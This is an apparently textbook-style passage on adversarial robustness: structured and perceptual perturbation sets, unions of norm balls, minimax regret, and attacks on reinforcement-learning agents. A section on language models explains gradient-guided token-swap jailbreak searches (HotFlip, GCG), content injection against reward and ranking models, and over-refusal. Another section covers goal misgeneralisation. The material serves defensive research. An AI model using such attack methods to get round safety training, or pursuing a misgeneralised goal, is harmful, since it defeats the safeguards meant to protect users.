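A linear classifier multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and answers according to the sign of the total. If the correct label $y$ is +1 or −1, the margin $y\sum_i w_i x_i$ is positive when the answer is right. An attacker who can move every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ does the most harm by moving each one in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. This lowers the margin by

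$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Suppose instead that the attacker can only make the whole image brighter or darker, which adds the same number, at most $\varepsilon$ in size, to every pixel. The margin then falls by at most

$$\varepsilon\, \Big|\sum_i w_i\Big|.$$

A linear classifier whose 100 weights alternate between 1 and −1 compares neighbouring pixels, much as an edge detector does. The worst perturbation in the $\ell_\infty$ ball lowers its margin by $100\varepsilon$, or about 3.1 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, while a uniform brightness shift does not change the margin. An image with a margin of 2 is therefore classified the same way after every permitted brightness shift, but faint stripes of the same strength can change its classification.

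Both sets have the form $\delta = Az$ with $\|z\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Each column of the matrix $A$ is a pattern that the attacker can add to the image, and the entries of $z$ are the amounts. The largest loss of margin is

$$\max_{\|z\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big(-y\, w^\top A z\big) = \varepsilon\, \|A^\top w\|_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The vector $A^\top w$ lists the classifier's response to each pattern. If $A$ is the identity, every pixel is its own pattern and the set is the ball. If $A$ is a single column of ones, the set contains only brightness shifts. With two columns, one for the left half of the image and one for the right, the attacker can change the brightness of each half separately. The matrix $A$ describes the structure of a perturbation, as the block-diagonal form of Δ does in control.

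Adversarial training of a linear classifier is equivalent to ordinary training with each margin reduced by the most that an allowed perturbation can lower it. Training against a norm ball discourages every large weight, whereas training against brightness shifts discourages only weights with a large sum. The second classifier can therefore keep useful edge detectors that training against the ball would suppress, which is how a structured set can recover accuracy, but its training does not limit the damage from striped perturbations.

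A deep network has no such formula, but the same training method still works. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ is $A^\top$ times its gradient with respect to the pixels, so projected gradient descent can update $z$ directly and project it back into its ball after each step.

### Different budgets for different features

Equal budgets make little sense for data whose entries mean different things. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, give malware as an example. Someone who disguises a malicious Android program cannot remove its permission to read the phone's location if the program needs that permission to do harm. They replaced the ball with the set

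$$\{\delta : \|\Omega\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\},$$

which is the case $A = \Omega^{-1}$ when Ω is invertible. If Ω is diagonal with entries 1 and 10, the attacker can change the first feature by ε and the second only by ε/10. The training attack takes its usual gradient step and then scales the perturbation down if it lies outside the set.

Erdemir and colleagues chose Ω in several ways. One version is a mask. The known attacks on Windows programs pad a file with extra bytes, which affects only three groups of features, so the mask lets the training attack change those groups and nothing else. Another version gives a larger budget to features that matter more to the answer. A third uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change against the spread and correlation of the data:

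$$\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix. For two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, raising both by 1 has a length of 1.03, and raising one while lowering the other has a length of 4.47. The set therefore allows an attacker to go much further along the usual pattern of the data than against it. The most successful version took Σ only from harmless examples, which led the training attack towards inputs that look harmless.

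For malicious PDF files, the researchers tested this version against EvadeML, an attack that adds, removes and swaps objects inside the file itself.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary test files | Attacked malicious files detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5% | 11.1% |
| $L_2$ ball | 97.6% | 87.4% |
| Mahalanobis set | 97.8% | 92.9% |

The structured sets also did better than the ball against attacks on Windows malware detection, credit scoring and spam detection, though the credit test had only 155 attacked examples. In the spam test, the researchers also used standard attacks that ignore the structure. With an average training perturbation of length 1, the ball-trained network detected 53% of the spam accounts altered by one of these attacks, DeepFool. The Mahalanobis-trained network detected 89% and was about one percentage point more accurate on ordinary accounts.

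The structured set seems to work better both inside and outside its own boundary, which looks better than the linear example allows. However, it was not smaller than the ball. Erdemir and colleagues matched the average $L_2$ length of the perturbations, so the Mahalanobis set reached further than the ball in some directions and less far in others. They also ran the standard attacks with a toolbox's default settings, and stronger attacks might narrow the gap.

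The mask and the Mahalanobis set also have different justifications. The mask is based on what byte padding can do to a file, so it fails if someone finds another way to alter one. The Mahalanobis set uses a covariance matrix that describes past data, which an attacker can ignore unless an unusual combination of features would reveal the attack.

Certificates are also easy to misread. Erdemir and colleagues trained a spam detector on the ball. For the same network, they could certify 34.7% of 1,000 spam accounts against the ball and 80.2% against the Mahalanobis set. The certificate contains the term $\varepsilon\|\Omega^{-1}\nu\|_q$, which is the linear classifier's loss of margin with the weights replaced by a vector ν computed backwards through the network. Changing Ω changes this term without making the network harder to fool, so the higher figure indicates better protection only if real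 attackers stay inside the Mahalanobis set.

### A set shaped by the other classes

In these sets the permitted changes are the same for every input. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, let them depend on the image. They call a direction $u$ unsafe for an image $x$ if moving far enough along it changes the correct label, and write $g(x,u)$ for the distance at which this happens. The projected displacement threat of a perturbation is

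$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{u \text{ unsafe}} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle, 0)}{g(x,u)}.$$

A perturbation that points away from every other class has zero threat, however large it is. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the correct labelling never changes while the threat is at most 1, so a classifier can be robust throughout this set without giving a wrong answer. No $L_p$ ball that covers the harmless changes has this property. However, computing $g$ exactly requires the correct label of every possible image, and Tramèr and colleagues had already proved that this circularity is unavoidable.

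The practical version uses training images instead. For ImageNet, the researchers chose 50 representative images of each class, treated the direction from $x$ to each image of another class as unsafe, and set $g$ to half the distance. That gives 49,950 directions. The result has a simple description, because

$$\langle \delta, u\rangle \le \tfrac12\|\tilde x - x\|_2 \iff \|(x+\delta) - x\|_2 \le \|(x+\delta) - \tilde x\|_2,$$

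where $\tilde x$ is the representative image and $u$ points towards it. A perturbed image has a threat of at most 1 exactly when it is at least as close to the original as to every representative image of another class. Heavy noise usually passes, since it moves the image a long way but not towards any other picture. But a few pencil strokes that turn a 3 into an 8 can also pass, because the altered digit may still be closer to the original 3 than to any stored 8.

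Muthukumar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, at five strengths each. To represent unsafe changes, they replaced one photograph with another of a different class. A limit on the $L_\infty$ norm that excluded these replacements also excluded many harmless corruptions, whereas a limit on the new measure separated the two groups well. The new measure did about as well as DreamSim, a learned measure of similarity tuned on human judgements. Replacing the whole photograph is an easy case, though, and the test contained no small edits that change the label.

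The same team attacked existing ImageNet networks with perturbations that had to satisfy both an $L_\infty$ limit of 16/255 and a limit on the new threat. Adding the second limit raised the most robust network's accuracy from 25% to 32% and the least robust one's from 4% to 17%. Some rise was inevitable, since the attacker had fewer options. The attack also searched the whole $L_\infty$ ball and only then moved its result into the smaller set, so a search within that set would probably find worse cases. The researchers acknowledge that adapted attacks often give lower accuracy. They left methods for training on the set to others.

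They also showed how the measure can use knowledge of the image's content. One variant counts only changes to the pixels of the main object. In their illustration, a corruption confined to the background has a threat of 1.4 under the original measure and 0 under the variant. This suits a defender who wants the label to depend only on the object. However, the variant relies on another neural network to outline the object, and an attacker may be able to mislead that network.

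### Unions of balls

A defender who cannot tell which ball describes the attacker can try to cover several. The attacker then chooses whichever ball does the most harm:

$$\max_{\delta \in S_1 \cup S_2} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \max\Big\{\max_{\delta \in S_1} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),\ \max_{\delta \in S_2} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big\}.$$

Requiring one classifier to withstand two types of attack can make a solvable problem impossible. Suppose an image has one strong pixel, which is 1 for class A and 0 for class B, and 100 weak pixels, which are 0.52 for class A and 0.48 for class B. An $L_\infty$ attacker with a radius of 0.05 can reverse all the weak pixels but barely affects the strong one, so a classifier that reads the strong pixel is safe. An attacker whose changes can total at most 1 (an $L_1$ limit) can reverse the strong pixel, but a classifier that adds up the weak pixels is safe,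 because moving their sum to the midpoint between the classes takes a total change of 2.

The attacker may now use either method. Turning the strong pixel of a class A image black gives a picture with one black pixel and 100 pixels at 0.52. Raising every weak pixel of a class B image by 0.04 gives the same picture. Any classifier must therefore get one of the two wrong, although each attack has a perfect defence on its own.

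Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied such trade-offs theoretically and experimentally. Their training runs a separate attack for each ball and updates the network on either the most harmful perturbation or all of them. Maini and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the attacks into one. At each step, their method computes one move for each norm and keeps the move that raises the loss most, so the attack can switch between norms from step to step.

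Maini and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ radius of 4/255 and an $L_1$ radius of 2000/255. They pointed out that Tramèr and Boneh had not mentioned restarting their attacks from several points, and more restarts might have lowered the earlier accuracies. Training and testing against a union of balls both depend on attacks that come close to the maximum loss in every ball, so a weak attack in any one of them can leave the model poorly defended or make it look more robust than it is.

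*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses this setting, defining its threat model as the union of $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ balls, each with its own radius. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) instead treats the radius of a single ball as uncertain. It draws a radius at random for each training example and uses a network whose final stage depends on that radius. Because balls of different radii are nested, worst-case training over all of them would mean training on the largest. Averaging over radii avoids this, but the defender still has to choose a radius when using the network.

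### Learned and perceptual sets

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proposed learning the set of permitted perturbations from examples. They trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the difference between an image and an altered copy into a short code and can then apply such a code to a new image. The set for an image consists of the results of applying every code whose norm is within a given limit. Training on photographs taken in different light, for example, would give a set of lighting changes without requiring a physical model of light. Erdemir and colleagues object that the method assumes access to the distribution of the test data. The set also contains only the kinds of changes the network learned to reproduce, and an attacker's alterations need not resemble the examples.

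In 2021 Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi proposed perceptual adversarial training, which replaces the pixel distance with LPIPS. LPIPS compares the internal activations that two images produce in an image-recognition network, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than $L_p$ norms do. The training attack searches for an image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original that fools the classifier.

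*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) reports results on CIFAR-10 for two training radii. In its table, "spatial" means an attack that moves pixels slightly, and "all four" means the attacker can choose the worst of the $L_\infty$, $L_2$, spatial and recolouring attacks for each image.

| LPIPS training radius | Clean images | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | Strongest LPIPS attack, radius 0.5 |
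|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 5.8% | 60.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

At the larger radius, training on one set gives some protection against attacks that look quite different in pixels and were not used in training, but clean accuracy falls by fifteen points, which is a large loss. The last column is more troubling. An attack at radius 0.5 stays inside the set of radius 1, yet it reduced the network's accuracy to 9.8%, so the attack used in training had evidently not come close to the worst case. An LPIPS set has a complicated, non-convex shape, which makes it harder for an attack to find the nearest permitted image after each step than it is with a ball.

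### Low-rank and sparse changes

An image is a matrix of pixels, so the singular values that control engineers apply to feedback loops also apply to perturbations. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020), in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, limited the trace norm, which is the sum of the singular values. This favours perturbations of low rank, in which every row is a combination of a few patterns. For a linear classifier whose weights form a matrix $W$, the loss of margin is

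$$\max_{\|\delta\|_{\mathrm{tr}} \le \varepsilon} \langle W, \delta\rangle = \varepsilon\,\bar\sigma(W).$$

The largest singular value appears here because it is the dual of the trace norm. If the 100 alternating weights form a 10 by 10 image, $\bar\sigma(W)$ is 10.

At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the loss, finds the rank-one matrix in the set that would raise the loss fastest, and takes a weighted average of that matrix and the current perturbation. Because the set is convex, the average stays inside it, so the attack needs no projection. Finding the rank-one matrix requires only the gradient's leading left and right singular vectors.

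Kazemi and colleagues tried the trace-norm attack on networks trained on the $L_\infty$ ball. A small CIFAR-10 network classified 81.3% of ordinary images correctly, 50.0% under projected gradient descent in the ball, 44.3% under the trace-norm attack at radius 1, and 3.1% at radius 3. The radius 3 result overstates the weakness, because those perturbations were on average twice as long in the $L_2$ norm as those from the ball. At radius 1 they were shorter than those from the ball, and the images looked unchanged to the researchers, so the fair comparison is 44.3% against 50.0%. On MNIST, the ball-trained networks lost only a few points even at radius 3. The researchers proposed the attack as a check on existing defences and did not train on the trace-norm set. Some defences repair an image by assuming that natural pictures have low rank and adversarial noise does not, and a low-rank perturbation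 breaks that assumption.

Sparse changes, which alter a few pixels by a lot, need a different distance. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses $\sum_i |\delta_i|^p$ with $p$ between 0 and 1. With $p = 1/2$, changing one pixel by 1 gives a distance of 1, whereas spreading the same total change evenly over 100 pixels gives a distance of 10.

Levine and Feizi's defence comes with a proof. The defence divides the range of each pixel into random bins and gives the network only the ends of the bin that contains the pixel's value. The network's input therefore changes only if a bin boundary falls between the old value and the new one. They choose the random widths so that the chance of this is $|\delta_i|^p$, or a fixed fraction of it. The network's average output over the random bins can then change by no more than the sum of these chances,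 which limits how fast any attack can reduce the lead of the top class. Each pixel can have its own concave function instead of $|\delta_i|^p$, so a defender can certify different budgets for different parts of an image. Levine and Feizi acknowledge that nobody had yet attacked a system within such a set in practice.

### When protection extends beyond the training set

Most of these experiments test some attack that was not in the training set, and the results vary a great deal. Dai and colleagues developed a theory of when protection should carry over. A defender trains on a source set $S(x)$ and meets an attacker with a larger target set $T(x)$ that contains it. Split the classifier into a feature extractor $h$ and a final stage that turns features into an answer. The variation of $h$ over a set $N$ is the average, over images, of the greatest distance between the features of two permitted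 versions of the same image:

$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

Let $x_1$ be the version in $T(x)$ with the highest loss, and let $x_2$ be any version in $S(x)$. The worst loss over $S(x)$ is at least the loss at $x_2$, so the extra loss that the larger set causes is at most the difference in loss between $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the final stage and the loss function magnify differences in the features by at most factors of σ and ρ, then on average

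$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h,T).$$

A defender cannot compute $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function $s$, which grows continuously from $s(0)=0$ and satisfies $V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor $h$ the training could produce. If such a function exists, reducing the variation over the known set $S$ also limits the variation over $T$.

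Whether small variation over one perturbation set limits a feature's variation over another depends on both sets. A linear feature $w^\top x$ varies by $2\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1$ over an $L_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon_\infty$ and by $2\varepsilon_2\|w\|_2$ over an $L_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon_2$. Since $\|w\|_2 \le \|w\|_1$, the $L_2$ variation is at most $\varepsilon_2/\varepsilon_\infty$ times the $L_\infty$ variation. This factor is about 16 for an $L_2$ radius of 0.5 and an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255, so small variation over the $L_\infty$ ball limits variation over the $L_2$ ball, but the limit can be very loose. If all 3,072 weights of a linear CIFAR-10 classifier have the same size, the actual ratio is about 0.29.

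If the source set contains only brightness shifts, the alternating weights have a variation of 0 over it. Multiplying the weights by a million leaves that variation at 0 but increases their variation over the ball a million-fold, so no expansion function exists. Controlling variation over one ball also controls it over other balls, because a ball contains a small change in every direction. A set with only a few patterns gives no control over the other directions. This is a theoretical argument against narrow sets when the defender is unsure which perturbations the attacker will use.

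*Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) makes a related argument about the perturbation ball itself. It concludes that, in an idealised model, adversarial training makes a network insensitive along the direction of the attack but can leave it sensitive in others. The paper concedes that adversarial training often makes real networks much less sensitive overall than ordinary training does, which weakens the argument in practice.

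Dai and colleagues turned their bound into a training method by adding λ times the variation over the source set to the adversarial loss. Their results for a small CIFAR-10 network are below, where "All attacks" means the attacker can use the training ball, larger $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ balls, spatial changes and recolouring.

| Training ball | Penalty λ | Clean images | Attacks in the training ball | Spatial attacks added | All attacks |
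|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 0 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| $L_2$, 0.5 | 0 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| $L_2$, 0.5 | 1 | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

Without the penalty, the ball gives almost no protection against small movements of pixels, though it protects against the recolouring attack, which lowered neither network's accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The penalty helps, but 12% accuracy against all attacks is still very poor, and with the penalty on the $L_\infty$ ball, accuracy on clean images fell by ten points.

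The penalty worked better with perceptual training. At an LPIPS radius of 0.5, a small penalty raised accuracy against all four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points, to 85.1%. Doubling the radius without the penalty had given similar protection, but with a clean accuracy of 71.6%. But the penalty also lowered accuracy against the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks by about seven points each.

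To check whether an expansion function exists for real networks, Dai and colleagues measured variation at 315 stages of training across 15 networks for each type of ball. A straight line with a modest slope bounded the target variation every time. This supports the method for networks that resemble those tested, all of which had undergone adversarial training. It doesn't establish the theory's condition, which has to hold for every feature extractor the training could produce. Dai and colleagues say the bound may be loose and they don't know whether it applies to neural networks in general.

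### Balls in the embedding space of language models

An attacker on a language model changes text, which can't be altered by tiny amounts the way pixel values can. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Replacing a token jumps from one embedding to another, so an attack limited to real tokens has to search among discrete replacements. HotFlip uses the gradient to identify promising swaps, and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) tests many such swaps at each step to find one that works. Running such a search for every training example takes a lot of computation.

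In continuous adversarial training, the developer attacks the embeddings directly. Let $e$ be the embeddings of a harmful request. A simple version of the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} -\log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid e + \delta)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_\theta(\text{helpful answer} \mid \text{harmless request})\Big].$$

The first term trains the model to refuse even after the worst shift of the embeddings, and the second keeps it useful. The attack needs only a few gradient steps because it can move the embeddings in any direction by any amount. Latent adversarial training applies the same procedure to the activations in the middle layers. The hope is that these depend more on meaning than on wording, so that a small shift there can stand in for a complete rephrasing of the request.

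If the nearest other token is at a distance of 1 and the radius is 0.1, this ball contains no text except the original request, so a user cannot type any of the nonzero perturbations in it. An engineer would remove a similarly impossible perturbation, the leak between two motors on separate shafts, from the set. Developers keep the impossible perturbations because finding them takes little compute and because a model that withstands them may also withstand real attacks.

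The perturbations also become possible if the attacker can run a copy of the model and feed it embeddings directly, or if the model accepts images, since an image reaches the model as numbers that can vary almost continuously.

Some real attacks lie outside the ball at any radius. A ten-token request is embedded as ten vectors, and shifting those vectors cannot produce an eleventh, so the ball never includes the same request with a sentence added. A small rotation of an image also lies outside the usual $L_\infty$ ball.

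*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) shows the practical effect in models that retrieve or rank documents and in reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. Stronger training on token swaps consistently improved resistance to swaps. Training with projected gradient descent, HotFlip or GCG did not reliably help against content injection, in which the attacker inserts extra text. Stronger training sometimes made injection more effective, as in ranking models trained on HotFlip swaps.

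Protection did carry over in the other direction for reward models. Training on injected content improved their resistance to swaps more than projected gradient descent did. The most useful training set for these models consisted of changes that an attacker can really make.

In the same experiments, adversarial training did not have to make the models less effective on ordinary text, and it often made them more effective. This is better than the usual result for images. It does not show that the same holds for chat models, because a scoring model returns a number and cannot refuse a request.

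For a chat model, the main drawback to expect is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The cause is the same as for the handwritten digits whose label changed inside the ball. "How do I kill a Python process?" shares most of its words with a request for help with a murder, and if the two have similar activations, a large enough ball around the harmful request includes the harmless one. The first term of the objective then trains the model to refuse both, and only the second term counteracts this.

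Raising λ or shrinking the radius reduces both over-refusal and protection. A model that refuses everything would pass every test of resistance to harmful requests, so a developer also has to measure refusals of harmless requests, including ones chosen because they sound dangerous.

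## Regret and probability in place of the worst case in adversarial training

Changing the perturbation set changes which perturbations a classifier must withstand, but training still minimises the worst-case loss over that set. A developer can instead keep the set and minimise the worst-case regret, as Savage did, or assign probabilities to the perturbations and let the classifier fail on a small share of them.

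### When regret equals the adversarial loss

In adversarial training, the unknown state is the list of perturbations that an attacker adds, one for each image. With error rate as the loss, a classifier's regret is its error rate on the altered images minus the lowest error rate that any classifier could have on them. If some classifier gets every image right under every permitted perturbation, that lowest error rate is always zero, so regret equals loss. Minimax regret and minimax loss then pick the same classifier, as they do whenever the best attainable loss is the same in every state.

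Such a classifier exists for the usual image datasets if, as Mangal and colleagues believe, images of different classes are at least two radii apart. At larger radii the balls overlap. On MNIST with a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, and even the best classifier is wrong about nine times in ten. But the attacker can also encode the label by giving one corner pixel a slightly different shade for each digit. A classifier that used this code would label every image correctly, so the regret of a real classifier is again its whole error rate.

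Regret differs from loss when the comparator itself makes mistakes. A developer might compare a model with the best one anyone has trained for a given attack strength, and at most strengths even that model makes many mistakes.

### An unknown attack strength

Suppose the developer expects an $L_\infty$ attack but doesn't know its radius. The error rates below are invented, and the radii are in units of 1/255.

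| Model | Radius 0 | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Worst error | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 65 points |
| B | 10% | 30% | 55% | 55% | 10 points |
| C | 20% | 34% | 45% | 45% | 15 points |

The minimax choice is C. Each ball contains the smaller ones, so a model's worst error is always at the largest radius, and its errors at the other radii don't affect the choice. The lowest error rates at the three radii are 5%, 30% and 45%. B is the minimax regret choice because it is never more than 10 points behind the best model at any radius, while C is 15 points behind on ordinary images.

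The better choice depends on who sets the radius. An attacker who can use radius 8 as easily as radius 4 will use 8, so B will make ten more mistakes per hundred images than C. Minimizing regret suits a developer whose users are mostly harmless and whose attackers differ in how much they can alter an image.

Minimax regret also has the menu dependence that troubled Chernoff. If another laboratory releases a model D with error rates of 40%, 38% and 35%, B's worst regret rises to 20 points while C's stays at 15, so the developer switches from B to C without ever using D.

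The frequency of each class can also be unknown. In 2007 Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro published a minimax regret classifier for this problem. The example below uses three malware filters, again with invented numbers.

| Filter | Harmless files blocked | Malicious files missed | Total errors if no files are malicious | Total errors if 20% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
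| Lenient | 1% | 30% | 1% | 6.8% |
| Strict | 4% | 12% | 4% | 5.6% |

If the malicious share is between 0 and 20%, the strict filter has the smallest worst-case error, 5.6%, but the lenient filter has the smallest worst-case regret, 1.2 percentage points against the strict filter's 4. If the share can be anything from 0 to 100%, both criteria select the strict filter. Each filter's error and regret are largest at one end of that range, and at both ends regret equals error, because a filter that blocks nothing makes no mistakes at 0 and one that blocks everything makes none at 100%. So choosing by regret changes the decision here only if the developer can rule out part of the range.

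### Regret under distribution shift

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that learns from one data distribution and then has to work on another from a known family. The standard worst-case method, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the largest expected loss over the family. Their method minimises the largest regret, and its comparator is the best model in the same class for each distribution. (Other researchers call regret of this kind excess risk, as in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023).)

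The main example has two distributions. Under the first, the outcome is always 0.1, and under the second, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each of the two available models predicts a single number and is scored by its squared error.

| Prediction | Loss, first distribution | Loss, second distribution | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

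The true averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is a reasonable prediction for both, but the worst-case method picks 0.6. No prediction can have an expected loss below 0.25 on a fair coin, so the coin determines the worst loss for both models, and the method accepts a large error on the first distribution for a tiny improvement on the coin. Regret subtracts the loss that neither model can avoid. A group of blurry photographs in a training set could affect an image classifier in the same way as the coin.

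Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which regret does worse. Three models have losses of 0, 0.5 and 0.51 on the first distribution and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on the second. The worst-case method picks the third model, which they call arguably the right choice. Minimax regret picks the second, accepting 0.5 more loss on the second distribution to save 0.01 on the first. If the first model were removed, minimax regret would also pick the third, even though neither criterion selects the first, so this is another case of menu dependence.

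Regret has a statistical advantage too. With squared error and a convex class of models, the part of the regret that comes from limited data shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. The worst loss of the standard method can approach its optimum no faster than $1/\sqrt n$. A hundred times more data therefore divides the regret error by 100, but divides the standard method's error by at most 10. Regret converges faster because it is the difference between two models' losses on the same noisy outcomes, and the subtraction removes most of the noise.

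The guarantees cover only test distributions that reweight the training data, with a limit on how much weight any example can gain. Reweighting can't add a stop sign with a sticker on it if the training set has none.

To compute the solution, a developer first trains the best model for each distribution in the family. In each round after that, the developer trains a model on a weighted mixture of the distributions, measures its regret on each, and raises the weights of those with high regret. A model picked at random from all the rounds has close to the smallest possible worst-case regret. Agarwal and Zhang set the number of rounds to $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so that the computation adds no more error than the limited data does. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, that would be 2.5 billion training runs, so anyone using the method on large networks would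 need shortcuts. The main text contains proofs but no experiments.

A developer could try the same loop when the attack strength is unknown, replacing each distribution with an attack radius and using a network trained at that radius as the comparator. The proofs do not cover this case, because the attacked images change whenever the network does.

### Attacks on what an agent observes

In reinforcement learning, a policy maps each observation to an action and is trained to earn high reward. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who alters the observations but not the world, for example by shifting the apparent position of a nearby car. The paper defines regret as the policy's expected reward without the attacker minus its expected reward with the attacker.

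This regret differs from Savage's because it compares a policy with itself instead of with the best alternative. For models A, B and C, it would be the error rate at radius 8 minus the error rate at radius 0, or 95, 45 and 25 points. A classifier that answers "cat" for every CIFAR-10 image is wrong 90% of the time at every radius, so its regret in this sense is zero. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that minimising their regret can lower performance when nobody attacks. One of their methods therefore trains a final policy to maximise the expected reward minus a multiple of the regret.

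Computing even this regret exactly would require a search over all the attacker's strategies, so the method approximates it. At each step, it takes the reward the action would earn if the observation were true and subtracts the lowest reward the same action could earn in any state the attacker could disguise as the observed one. The policy minimises the discounted sum of these differences. A driving policy that does this avoids situations where a small error about position matters, which can mean leaving more room around other cars.

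The approach was compared with earlier defences on a simulated highway, where higher scores are better. The learned attacker is itself a reinforcement learning agent that minimises the driver's reward, and its attack radius was about 20% larger than the one used in training.

| Method | No attack | Learned attacker | Gradient attack, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 24.9 | 3.7 | 15.7 |
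| RADIAL (keeps actions stable under small changes) | 28.6 | 2.4 | 15.0 |
| WocaR (raises the worst-case reward) | 21.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Regret, with Q-learning | 24.9 | 22.7 | 18.8 |
| Regret, with policy gradients | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.0 |

The advantage was smaller or absent on other tasks. For a simulated running robot, RADIAL's score fell from 4,724 to 4,008 under one attack, and the policy-gradient version of the regret method fell from 4,426 to 4,240. In the video game Pong, the Q-learning version scored 14 against the learned attacker, while WocaR scored 18.7. Belaire and colleagues explain that rewards in Pong are often the same whatever the agent does, which leaves little regret to learn from.

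Regret methods can limit the damage from successful attacks even when they prevent fewer of them. When an attacker struck only at chosen moments, just 5% of the attempts against RADIAL changed its action, but its highway score fell from about 22 to 4.2. Against one regret method, 60% of the attempts changed the action, yet the score was still 20.1. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) extends this line of work by having the agent assign probabilities to the true states that could lie behind a possibly false observation. The agent then minimises a form of regret for individual actions.

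### Choosing training environments by regret

Savage's regret has a clearer use in choosing what an agent trains on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses it to reduce goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In the paper's simplest case, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner, so it may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

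Ordinary training maximises the average reward. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, and the reward in each maze is at most 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then gets an average reward within 0.01 of the best possible, so a training run that stops that close to the best may produce this mouse. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after deployment, the mouse will usually fail.

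Minimax regret removes this possibility in theory. It compares a policy's performance in each maze with that of the best policy for that maze. Since the mouse can see the whole maze, one policy could be best in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy with a worst-case regret of at most 0.01 therefore loses at most 0.01 on any mixture of the permitted mazes, however rare some of them were in training.

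Maximising the worst reward would not have the same effect. If the cheese is walled off in one maze, every policy gets zero there, so all policies have the same worst reward. Every policy has zero regret in that maze, because the best policy also gets zero.

In practice, a program searches for mazes with high regret while the mouse trains, as Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such programs. One stores and replays mazes on which the current policy has high regret, and the other also edits the stored mazes to make new ones. In two of the three games, ordinary training went wrong until about 10% of the training mazes separated the two goals, and in the third until about 1%. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods gave the right behaviour at 1%. The editing method, with exactly computed regret, worked in every game at every nonzero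 share they tried, down to one maze in 100,000.

Exact regret requires the best possible reward for each maze, which was computable only because the games were small. The usual substitute is the highest reward the agent has earned in that maze. In a game with keys and chests, agents rarely earned a high reward by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the estimated regret was too low and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. When the generator never produced a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the programs had none to replay, and only an editor able to create such mazes prevented the failure. The theory also assumes that the designers' reward is correct in the rare mazes.

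The program that picks the mazes acts as an adversary, but it serves the designer's purposes. An attacker on a deployed classifier, by contrast, wants a high loss and has no reason to care whether another classifier would have done better.

### Random sampling of plant errors

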